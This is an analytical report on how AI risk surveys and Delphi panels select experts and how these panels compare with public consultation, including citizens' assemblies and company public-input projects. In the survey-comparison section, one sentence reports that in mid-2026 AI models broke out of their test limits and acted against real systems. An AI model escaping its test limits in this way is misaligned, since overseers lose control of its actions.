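Both panels selected people mainly by credentials, in the broad sense of publications and job titles. Credentials are easy to check and show that other specialists have accepted someone's work. They are a poor guide when a question falls between professions, or when the people who know the answer work in a trade without formal qualifications.

Researchers can also choose people for their past accuracy rather than their reputation, as forecasting tournaments do with superforecasters. But nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, and in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions did not correlate significantly with estimates of long-term risk. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because they thought generalist forecasters lacked the knowledge to distinguish 24 kinds of AI risk, accepting that the specialists' probabilities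 might be less well calibrated.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans proposed a different test in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), based on what a person can do. People with contributory expertise can do a field's work, while people with interactional expertise can only discuss it competently with those who do. Collins tested his own interactional expertise after decades of studying gravitational-wave physicists. In a test reported in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine researchers in the field read both sets of answers without names. Seven could not tell which answers were the physicist's, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

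Many AI governance researchers have interactional expertise in machine learning. They cannot train a large language model, but they can follow an argument between people who can, and notice when one of them dodges a question. Neither publications nor job titles measure this ability directly.

The distinction is harder to apply to a whole panel on AI risk, because the subject includes many kinds of work, such as training models, protecting power grids and deciding welfare claims. Someone with contributory expertise in one of these is usually an outsider to the others, so a team still has to decide which kinds of work matter.

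### What the Cumbrian sheep farmers knew

In 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The British government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there, and its scientists expected the problem to pass within about three weeks. They based this on their knowledge of clay soils, which bind caesium and keep it from plants. But the hills are largely peat, and the grass there kept absorbing caesium. The last restrictions in Britain did not end until 2012.

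The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and described the dispute in *Misunderstood Misunderstandings* (1992). In one experiment, scientists tested whether a clay mineral reduced contamination by spreading it on plots and fencing sheep in. The farmers warned that hill sheep, used to roaming, would lose condition in enclosures and spoil the results. The scientists went ahead and later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason. They also advised farmers to keep sheep in the cleaner valleys for longer, although the farmers knew the valleys did not have enough grass.

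This is a hard case for anyone who selects experts by credentials, because only the scientists had them. A specialist in upland soils might have caught the error about peat, so on that point the government needed a different scientist. But only someone who kept hill sheep was likely to foresee the trouble with the fences and the grass.

The farmers' experience also had limits. Many suspected that some of the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site and was older than Chernobyl. They had reasons for this, including a fire there in 1957 and a long history of official secrecy, but only laboratory measurements could determine where the caesium came from.

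Collins and Evans concluded that the farmers were experts without certificates, and that calling them "lay experts" is confusing. On their account, the farmers belonged in the discussion because they had contributory expertise in hill farming, not because they were members of the public. Wynne objected in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) that this takes the question for granted. Someone has to decide what the problem is before anyone can say who is expert enough to answer, and he thought the public should have a part in that decision. For example, soil scientists are the obvious people to ask how fast caesium levels will fall, but farmers are better placed to say how a farm can survive the restrictions.

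### Three candidates for an AI risk panel

The same tests give different results for three people who might have something to say about AI risks: a content moderator who removes abusive material from a social media site, a safety engineer at a nuclear plant, and a woman whose welfare claim an automated system wrongly refused.

| Test | Content moderator | Nuclear safety engineer | Person wrongly refused a benefit |
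|---|---|---|---|
| Entry rules of the 2026 Delphi study | Probably fails | Fails without AI work | Fails |
| Track record | Yes, if reviewers check the moderator's decisions | Weak, because accidents are rare | None |
| Contributory expertise | In moderation | In safety engineering | Usually none |
| Interactional expertise in AI | Perhaps | Could acquire it | Perhaps, after a long appeal |
| Knowledge from experience | What gets past the filters | How safety rules fail in daily use | How refusals and appeals work |

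A content moderator might meet the Delphi study's definition of an expert but not its entry rules. Saeri and colleagues counted as an expert anyone who knows a great deal about the harms of AI, or who has worked or published on finding, judging or reducing them. Someone who has spent three years sorting AI-generated abuse from harmless jokes fits that description. But if they work for a content moderation contractor, the job would probably not count as a relevant role under the entry rules, because the contractor is not an AI lab, a safety organisation or a think tank.

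Twenty years without a meltdown at one plant is a poor track record for judging the engineer, since most badly run plants would also get through twenty years. The engineer does know how staff get around a safety rule when it slows them down. The difficulty is applying that knowledge to AI, which requires enough interactional expertise to know where the comparison fails. The 2026 panel may have included people like this, because two of the paper's co-authors are from an Australian research centre on human factors, the study of how people and technical systems work together.

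The refused claimant would fail every test except experience, yet she could help answer one of the study's main questions, how vulnerable affected people are. She knows whether the refusal letter gave a reason, how long she waited for someone to answer the phone, and whether she could pay the rent in the meantime. One panellist argued on behalf of people like her that a bank is highly vulnerable to biased AI but the person who doesn't get the loan is "extremely vulnerable". An expert can make that point without having been refused, but would find it harder to know which remedy would have helped.

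A claimant who has seen one case can say little about how often an automated decision system goes wrong. She may not even know whether the software made a mistake or correctly applied a bad rule. An auditor with access to thousands of decisions could answer both questions. A panel would also need to hear from many claimants, including some for whom the system worked, before drawing conclusions from their experience.

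The sensible test of expertise is therefore whether someone can answer a particular question. Saeri and colleagues applied this test to topics by asking panellists to rate only the risks they knew about. They could also have divided up the questions, letting claimants rate the vulnerability of affected people without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

### Different experts, different worries

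Experts chosen in different ways might give different answers about AI, but recent surveys are hard to compare because they asked about different things.

| Group | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| 111 US national security practitioners, April to July 2026 | Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33% |
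| The same 111 practitioners | Probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 | One in four gave a double-digit figure |
| 350 foreign policy experts, 2026 | Will domestic institutions keep up with AI? | 5% expected this |

The safety leaders answered before a summit on existential risk and agreed to make their answers public. Their 25% and the national security practitioners' 33% are forecasts of different events, so the practitioners' higher figure over a much shorter period doesn't necessarily mean they are more alarmed. An AI system can operate outside human control for an afternoon without disempowering humanity. In July and August 2026, several incidents came to light in which AI models broke out of their test limits and acted against real systems. On a loose reading, the event the practitioners were asked to forecast has already happened. The middle half of their answers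 ran from 15% to 75%, perhaps because they read the question in different ways.

The order reverses for catastrophe. Only a quarter of the practitioners gave catastrophe a probability of 10% or more, while about three-quarters of the safety leaders gave 14% or more for extinction or disempowerment. This fits the guess that people who choose to work on existential risk consider it likely. However, the safety leaders' question covered an extra fifty years, so the difference in outlook may be smaller than it appears.

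The two groups gave similar dates for artificial general intelligence. The safety leaders' median was 2033, and 63% of the practitioners expected it by 2032. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that their panel's dates are also close to those of professional forecasters, and take this as a sign that different communities can foresee the same leap in capability. They may be right, but people who work on AI policy also read these forecasts, so the agreement is not fully independent evidence.

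The foreign policy experts answered questions about power. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* describes a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In that survey, 46% expected a few actors to control the most advanced AI in 2035, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens. Nobody can convert these answers into a probability of catastrophe. Like the practitioners in the national security survey, the foreign policy experts had little confidence that institutions were ready for AI.

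Economists polled in September 2026 raised different concerns, mainly about finance. In NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026), 151 business economists were optimistic about AI and productivity but increasingly attentive to how companies finance data centres. The World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026) likewise describes AI as the leading source of optimism and lists a fall in asset prices among the prominent concerns. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) mentions the fear of extinction, then turns to overvalued companies and the scale of AI investment. These results don't show that economists consider extinction unlikely, since a survey about interest rates and budget deficits gives respondents no occasion to bring it up.

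Two other designs make comparison easier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public in a single exercise. Where these groups answered the same question, differences between them cannot come from its wording. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* and its European counterpart regularly poll the same economists, more than 80 in all, on current topics. These economists did not join to talk about AI, so strong feelings about it are less likely to have shaped the membership than on an AI risk panel recruited through AI safety networks.

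### When company staff judge company practice

In 25 interviews, Field and colleagues found that researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

The interviewees had several explanations. One former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched confident objections turn out to be false every couple of years. Others said that companies attract believers. Sceptics pointed out that companies have reasons to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Academics have incentives too. One PhD student said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

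These explanations lead to different predictions. If inside experience is the cause, researchers should change their minds after joining a company. If companies attract believers, new employees should arrive with these views. If money is the cause, people's views should change after they leave and sell their shares. The four former company researchers had mixed views on how clear the path was, but interviewing four people once cannot show which explanation is right. AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected, which favours the company researchers' view of its speed but is not evidence that their employers' safeguards work.

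The conflict of interest is greater when employees judge their own company's practices, as 25 of the 51 respondents did in 2023. They were less keen than the other respondents on pausing development, but without their reasons, it is unclear whether they wanted to protect their employers or knew of practical problems that outsiders overlooked.

Excluding company staff from a panel would remove their bias but also lose much of what they know. Staff know how many days testers had before the last release, which warnings managers ignored and which safeguards engineers routinely switch off. Outsiders can check such facts, at least in principle. After hearing them, a panel without company staff could judge whether, for example, ten days of testing is enough. When insiders do give ratings, researchers should report them separately, as Schuett and colleagues did.

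Saeri and colleagues argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limits the influence of panellists' interests. Anonymity protects employees who want to criticise their employer, but it doesn't change the financial interest of someone with shares in an AI company, and aggregation makes the effect of that interest harder to detect. The effect on this study was probably small, since only nine panellists came from leading AI companies.

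Funders have interests as well. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, and two of its employees are co-authors of the paper. The researchers say the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the national security survey, also hosts a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. These connections don't show that the results are wrong, but they are good reasons to publish the full questionnaire, since a funder can influence a survey through its questions even if it doesn't alter the answers.

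### Convenience, a small field or conviction

Panels on AI risk draw heavily on researchers and policy specialists in Europe and rich English-speaking countries, largely because they are convenient to recruit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call theirs a convenience sample, and Schuett and colleagues took availability into account. A policy researcher can email fifty acquaintances in a morning, but finding fifty people who were wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm could take months and would probably require help from a charity or law centre.

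The small size of the field also plays a part, particularly in 2023, and leads to overlap between studies. At least two of the 33 named respondents from 2023 are also co-authors of the 2026 Delphi paper. Tkeshelashvili is another co-author, and Tkeshelashvili's own report cites the Delphi study to show that AI experts share the national security community's concerns. One person among 272 hardly affects the numbers, but readers who see several expert surveys agree cannot assume that the panels were entirely separate. Field size does not explain why neighbouring professions are missing, since there are many nuclear and aviation safety engineers.

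Some teams also exclude people because they believe those people don't belong on the panel, and sometimes they are right. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wanted to know how national security practitioners think because these people make decisions about AI, so the refused claimant had no place on their panel. It is harder to show that researchers think affected people have nothing to contribute. Schuett and colleagues recommended surveys of the public and participatory methods, and Saeri and colleagues suggested reweighting future samples to represent stakeholder groups better. Researchers who thought only specialists matter probably would not make these suggestions, although recommending a broader study is much easier than running one.

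We can't tell from the make-up of expert panels how often the field consults people other than experts, because a researcher who preferred to work with welfare claimants would have run a different kind of study. A fairer test of researchers' convictions would be to give teams the money and contacts to include affected people and see how many did so.

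## Expert panels compared with public and community consultation

Critics sometimes claim that AI safety and governance researchers prefer expert panels to community consultation. The make-up of expert panels cannot settle whether they do, so the claim needs other evidence.

### Looking for a count

A fair test of the claim would be to count how often the field uses each method, or to ask researchers to choose between them for the same question and budget. No published study seems to have done either, so the claim rests on examples, although a few studies help to narrow it.

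The closest comparison is in *Studying People to Study AI*, which surveyed researchers on methods with and without human participants for four AI risks. Sociotechnical researchers, who study AI with the tools of psychology and social science, rated methods involving people 0.74 points higher on a five-point scale when a risk was serious and already present. Technical researchers' preference was 0.32 points smaller. For human extinction, a serious but future risk, the paper's statistical model implies that technical researchers preferred methods involving people by only about 0.1 points.

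However, some of these methods involved asking experts. For extinction, these were working with expert red teamers and interviewing teams that had deployed powerful AI systems. A researcher who wanted to hear only from specialists could have given both the top rating. None of the methods in the survey gave affected people a say in what to study or build.

Respondents also rated how much different obstacles had kept them from doing research with people, on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4. Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, and doubts about whether such studies are useful or robust 1.2 (1.1 among technical researchers). These answers suggest that lack of time and money matters more than doubts about the method. However, people may not like to admit that they look down on a method, and the team recruited mainly through a conference that attracts several disciplines.

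Reviews in neighbouring fields mostly classify studies by how much say participants had, and those participants could be experts. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) reviewed 59 papers that explored possible futures of computing. In 21 of them, participants only gave feedback, ranked options or gave similar input. In another 17, they helped create the scenarios but had less authority than the researchers. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites earlier work that used Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder, a scale that runs from manipulating citizens to giving them control. That work placed most participatory AI research on the lower rungs, where organisers inform or consult people without sharing control.

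In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 32% of the AI practitioners surveyed said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. However, the respondents were commercial developers, not safety researchers, and developers who ignore affected people may ignore outside experts too.

In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) compiled an atlas of 131 projects in which affected people, community representatives or frontline workers could influence an AI system. These participants usually helped define the problem, evaluate the system or oversee it, but rarely helped build the model. The projects are concentrated in a few countries, perhaps partly because the searches relied mainly on English and German sources. There is no matching count of expert panels to compare with the atlas.

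These studies support the claims that technical researchers value research with people somewhat less than social scientists do and that affected people seldom get much control over AI projects. They don't show that safety researchers would choose a panel over a consultation if both were equally easy.

Experts sometimes overlook the public. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore discusses a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed in July 2026. It called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act, and mentioned society only as a beneficiary. Landemore is a political theorist who designs citizens' assemblies, so she has an interest in the matter, but her description of the statement is accurate. There are also examples of experts taking the public into account, many of them from AI companies.

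### Public input at AI companies

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The organisers trained a model on the public's list, and in some areas its answers were less biased than those of a model trained on the company's list.

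Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because it compared one public list with one company list, and a second list by another small team might also have reduced bias. Anthropic did not make the process routine. According to Landemore, a small internal team, with input from the model and a few outside experts, wrote the constitution that the company published in January 2026.

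OpenAI also began work on public input in 2023, when it chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to develop ways of collecting it. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* criticises the experiments for staying disconnected from the company's decisions about releases. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, which describes the models' intended behaviour, and changed some of the text. This gave the public some influence over the models' behaviour, but none over whether or when OpenAI releases them.

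Other companies have reached more people. Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online discussions, and its two later forums on generative AI each had more than 1,000 participants. In one week in 2025, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 users of Anthropic's Claude how they used AI and what they hoped for from it, but these users did not discuss their answers with one another.

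In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a Google DeepMind team (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could make discussion cheaper. The team had 746 people divide an AI safety budget using three methods. In the first, each person joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other members of the public. In the second, an AI agent interviewed the person and then argued on their behalf. In the third, an AI model interviewed the person and drew up the budget alone.

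Most people preferred to take part themselves. They were least satisfied with the single model. Having an agent represent them closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. But even in the "direct" discussion, each participant was the only human present, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would compare an AI representative with a real assembly of their neighbours.

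These projects show that people working on AI safety sometimes consult the public. In most of them, though, the company made every important decision itself, which is consistent with a preference for experts.

### Assemblies, campaigns and a city's algorithm

Some newer projects are independent of AI companies. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish, panels in Utah and a state programme called Engaged California. It doesn't describe their results, so it shows growing interest but not whether any of these projects has changed a law.

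Campaigners want similar processes internationally. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make community assemblies central to international AI governance, published recommendations in July 2026 for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to consider how fast the most advanced AI should develop.

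A consultation can also resemble an expert panel. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers studied a city's algorithm with municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society organisations. They chose these groups partly for their expertise in governing algorithms, and the ombudsmen and civil society organisations effectively stood in for residents. An ombudsman who has read hundreds of complaints may know more about common problems than any single resident. But the ombudsman's files would not include people who never complained, perhaps because they did not know an algorithm was involved.

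### Deaths and lost votes on one scale

A researcher can respect the public and still want to ask experts first. The argument for this is that questions about AI risk are mostly factual, that trained people know more of the facts, and that whatever affected people know has already reached the experts through research, complaints and news reports. If all this is true, a large consultation would be expensive and produce little new information.

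*Democratizing AI Governance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws on Étienne Klein's book *Le goût du vrai* to argue that the scientific method and the democratic process are fundamentally incompatible. This argument applies only to factual questions, such as whether a safeguard works, which a vote cannot settle. It does not cover how much risk a town should accept, because an experiment cannot settle that, and many items in expert surveys are only partly factual.

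| Survey item | What evidence could settle | What depends on values |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies should pause if they detect dangerous capabilities (2023 survey) | Whether pausing lowers the risk | How much delay the lower risk is worth |
| How vulnerable affected people are to discrimination (Delphi study of AI risks) | How many people lose loans, jobs or benefits | How serious each loss is |
| How responsible suppliers of computing power are (Delphi study of AI risks) | Whether they could prevent the harm | Whether they have a duty to |
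| New citizen panels on AI in the EU (European policy Delphi) | How likely the EU is to create them | Whether it should |
| AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity by 2050 (forecasting panel) | The whole question | Nothing |

In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues similarly describe disagreement about who is vulnerable as "largely empirical" and disagreement about who is responsible as "largely normative", meaning that it depends on values. More data could show who is exposed to a risk, but not where legal liability should fall.

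This distinction is useful, but both ratings involve a mix of facts and value judgements. The responsibility rating included whether an actor has the skills and resources to act, which is a factual question. The vulnerability rating included how much an actor would be harmed, so a panellist might have to weigh a bank's fine against a family's lost home.

The severity ratings also depend on values, though less obviously. On the study's scale, systematic voter suppression is "substantial", the same level as 1 to 99 casualties. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths would be equivalent to voter suppression, but they had to choose an answer before the panel began, so panellists gave their probabilities on a scale that already included that answer.

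A different severity scale could change the results even if the forecasts stayed the same. Suppose a panellist puts 40 points on negligible harm and 60 on systematic voter suppression. The study's scale gives an average severity of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. If the scale had placed voter suppression one level higher, the same forecast would score 2.8. The five most severe risks in the study were only 0.05 points apart, so a much smaller change in scores could have reordered them.

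Experts are the right people to ask how likely an AI-assisted voter suppression campaign is, but they have no special authority to decide how many deaths it is equivalent to. A representative group of citizens could have helped set the scale's levels before the experts used it.

### What trained people know

The second part of the argument, that trained people know more of the facts, is often true. A cybersecurity specialist can estimate how often attackers get past a company's login page, while most people would have to guess. When pollsters asked the British public whether AI companies should need permission to train on publicly available text and images, 25% answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the AI researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed.

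Experts in one subject can be mistaken for experts on everything a question touches. *Explainable AI* (2024) reports a two-round Delphi study on what makes a good explanation of a medical AI system's output. The researchers invited health professionals, AI developers and theorists from fields such as psychology and law, but not patients. Doctors know what they need to hear before they trust a diagnosis, but they may need patients to tell them whether they understood it when it was passed on.

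Leaving patients out might have changed the answer. O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers were on average less concerned than the British public about the need for AI systems to explain their decisions. Researchers may have better reasons for their view, since they know how unreliable some explanations are, or they may be less likely to imagine AI systems making decisions about them.

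### Do experts already speak for the public?

Public consultation would be less necessary if experts shared the public's concerns. Several surveys have compared the two groups.

| Statement | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% of AI researchers | 57% in the UK |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% of AI researchers | 36% in the UK |
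| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% of US AI experts | 17% in the US |
| The government may not go far enough in regulating AI | 56% of US AI experts | 58% in the US |
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% of Anthropic staff who responded | 39% in the US |

The first two rows come from O'Donovan and colleagues, who reused questions that the UK's Office for National Statistics had asked the public in 2023. The next two come from the Pew Research Center's 2025 study, which included 1,013 AI experts. The last comes from Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026).

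Experts are much more hopeful than the public, but the two groups have similar views about some dangers. The researchers in the London survey and the British public chose the same top three harms, including disinformation. For the fourth, the public chose worse customer service and the researchers chose less social interaction. Some of this agreement may exist because both groups chose from the same list. The researchers also lived all over the world and answered a year later than the public, although the team found no substantial differences between researchers in Britain and those elsewhere.

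Experts and the public can also appear to disagree because one group answers "don't know" more often. For example, 47% of university researchers wanted AI companies to get explicit permission from creators to use their work as training data, compared with 37% of the British public. Excluding "don't know" answers, the share is about 49% in both groups.

Anthropic's surveys similarly found that its staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do but expected very different things from it by 2030. Anthropic's employees have a financial interest in AI progress, and one company's workforce does not represent experts in general.

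In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Americans were optimistic about scientific advances but concerned about jobs, and pessimism outweighed optimism overall. AI researchers in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues were almost evenly split between wanting faster and slower progress, but the two results come from different questions asked three years apart.

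An expert panel might therefore give a fair idea of which harms worry the public, but it would be a poor guide to whether people think AI is worth those harms, a judgment governments often have to make.

### Why an opinion poll is not a consultation

A good poll can measure these differences cheaply, and a well-drawn sample of a thousand people will reflect national opinion better than an assembly of forty. But respondents can only answer the questions in front of them. The British public, for example, could choose poor customer service as a harm because it was on the list of options. Respondents also can't ask what a term means, hear the case against their view, or object that the pollster has asked about the wrong thing.

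*Surveys Considered Harmful?* examined 44 papers with public surveys about AI, along with a pilot survey in six countries. It found that such surveys are vulnerable to Western assumptions, including in how they present ethical concepts. For example, a survey might accurately measure how many people think AI threatens "individual privacy" in a place where people worry more about who controls their community's data.

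Some designs combine polling with discussion. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. Like a Delphi study, this shows how opinions change when people hear reasons, but participants talk to one another directly, usually with a moderator.

### What arthritis patients added

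The last claim in the argument for asking experts first is that they already know what affected people know. Medicine is a good test of this claim because doctors talk to patients every day.

In the early 1990s, rheumatologists agreed on a core set of outcomes for every trial of a rheumatoid arthritis treatment to measure. It covered swollen joints, tender joints, pain, physical disability, signs of inflammation in the blood, and overall assessments by the patient and the doctor. Researchers had chosen these outcomes, although patients supplied several of the measurements.

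In 2002, OMERACT, an international group that works out what rheumatology trials should measure, invited patients to take part in its conference. The patients said fatigue was among the worst parts of the disease and that trials were neglecting it. Researchers then interviewed more patients and checked whether existing questionnaires could measure fatigue reliably. In 2006, the group recommended that trials measure fatigue alongside the core set of measures wherever possible, as Kirwan and colleagues reported in 2007.

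Doctors had heard patients complain of tiredness for decades, but it was not on the list, perhaps because fatigue doesn't show up on an X-ray and many doctors saw it as a side effect of pain or inflammation. So experts can have plenty of contact with affected people and still leave out something important. Even with patients involved, experts were needed to find out whether a questionnaire measured fatigue or just low mood.

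A list of AI harms could have the same kind of gap. On the severity scale in the 2025 Delphi study, a financial loss of under $10,000 is "negligible". A woman who loses three months of benefits because of a faulty algorithm might lose less than that and still be evicted. Panellists could add up the losses of everyone in her position, but the scale had no obvious place for her eviction, which a panel of claimants would probably have noticed.

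### Patients on AI panels

Some AI studies have included patients, but examples of patients changing what researchers measured are hard to find. *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study on AI-assisted robots for removing blood clots from the brain after a stroke. The panel considered how to test these robots and measure their success. Two of its 22 members were patient representatives, and all members completed all three rounds.

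A charity representative who had attended the preparatory meeting decided not to join the panel, because the Delphi exercise was beyond their technical capability. The charity still contributed to the final statement. This was a reasonable way to keep the charity involved, but the panel's ratings included none from its representative.

Two patients on a panel of 22 can propose an item but can't do much to get it accepted. If a study requires 80% of panellists to agree that an outcome is essential, at least 18 must agree, so the two patients would need 16 of the other 20 to agree with them. If only 15 did, the study would drop the outcome, and a reader who saw only the total would not know that both patients considered it essential.

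Organisers can avoid this by reporting patients' ratings separately and recruiting enough patients to make those ratings informative. Some medical Delphi studies require agreement among patients and, separately, among clinicians. Organisers can also give each group different questions. For example, engineers could rate how accurately an artificial blood vessel imitates a real one, while patients judge whether speaking clearly after a stroke matters more than walking unaided.

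Rose suggests a similar division for AI policy, in which the public sets values and priorities and experts work out how to put them into practice. This is a sensible starting point, but putting values into practice involves further value judgements. If citizens said that AI must not undermine democracy, experts would still have to decide whether a misleading advert counts as "minor" or "severe" harm. They would need to take choices like this back to the citizens.

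### Why ask people who may add nothing new

Consultation can be worthwhile even when it produces no new information. People who will bear a risk have a claim to be asked about it, just as a patient has a right to refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends. Landemore argues that a few people are making decisions about AI for everyone else, and that more people need a say before consequential decisions are made.

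Consultation may also increase trust, although the evidence is weaker than advocates suggest. Rose, who helped build Meta's public engagement programme, cites figures from Taiwan, where public trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as the government introduced new digital participation tools and made other changes. Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and handled the first year of the pandemic unusually well, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the tools.

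Affected people can also challenge a study's question. While an expert panel might spend three rounds on how to make a benefits algorithm fairer, claimants might ask why the city needs the algorithm, or whether the city could use it only to approve claims and leave every refusal to a person. Experts could raise these questions too, but they are less likely to if the invitation says the study is about fairness metrics.

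### Cost, secrecy and token involvement

Cost is the most practical objection to consultation. One interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* lost a grant and had to abandon a study of how people interact with AI, which was estimated to cost $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. A third said fieldwork with partner organisations might take ten times as long for a smaller study. These figures compare research involving people with research on computers, so they exaggerate the extra cost of consulting the public instead of a panel. But finding and supporting forty benefit claimants would still cost more than emailing forty academics. Researchers can save money by consulting people only on questions where their answers could change the result.

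Speed is a harder problem, because a company may release several models while a citizens' assembly is still meeting. Landemore accepts this and proposes three stages. First, AI systems would consult people around the world and draft a statement of principles within months. Second, people would discuss the draft with one another online. Third, local, national and global assemblies could amend or replace it. If time ran out, the early results would still be available.

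The weakness of this plan is that its first stage depends on AI companies and their models. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. A model that summarises millions of opinions could skew the summary toward its own values. Because the companies have the most to lose from strict rules, someone else would need to check the summaries against the original answers.

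AI representatives could also create new inequalities. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 simulated discussions about budgets. People had more influence on the result if they told their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative, or if their agents spoke later. The choice of model mattered too. Someone who knew how to instruct an agent, or could afford a better one, might therefore get more than a fair share of the budget. Organisers could limit this by giving everyone the same model and fixing the length of messages.

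The same team found that a vague task can produce worthless agreement. When the agents wrote general policy statements, the simulated people they represented were easily satisfied, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Real disagreement appeared only when the agents had to divide a fixed budget. The 2023 survey of company practices needed trade-offs for the same reason, and consultations with real people probably do too.

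Another objection is that the public sometimes can't judge technical questions, as the stroke charity's representative recognised. But juries handle complicated evidence after experts explain it, and experts need preparation too. In the Delphi study on medical explanations, every participant, including the specialists, received educational material.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. A company can't show a citizens' assembly how its unreleased model might help someone make a pathogen. Anthis and colleagues suggest that AI agents could represent people in decisions that depend on private information. Their budget exercise did not test this. People also could not check whether an agent had represented them well if it wasn't allowed to explain its vote. A simpler solution is for citizens to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. Specialists with access to the secret results could then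 judge whether the model exceeds that limit.

People who volunteer for a consultation may have stronger feelings about the subject, or more free time, than most people. Expert panels that accept volunteers have the same problem. Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually invite people by lottery and then balance the group by age, sex, education and other characteristics. This helps, although most people invited still decline. Payment and childcare can make it easier for poorer people and parents to accept.

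The objection that consultation is often just for show comes mainly from people who want more of it. *Lost in Translation* (2025) argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns about AI. *Studying People to Study AI* warns of "human-washing", in which researchers include people superficially to make their work look valid. A company that consults thousands of users and then does what it had already planned may leave them more cynical than if it had never asked. To prevent this, organisers can announce beforehand which decision is still open, who will make it and the deadline for that person to publish a reply to each recommendation.
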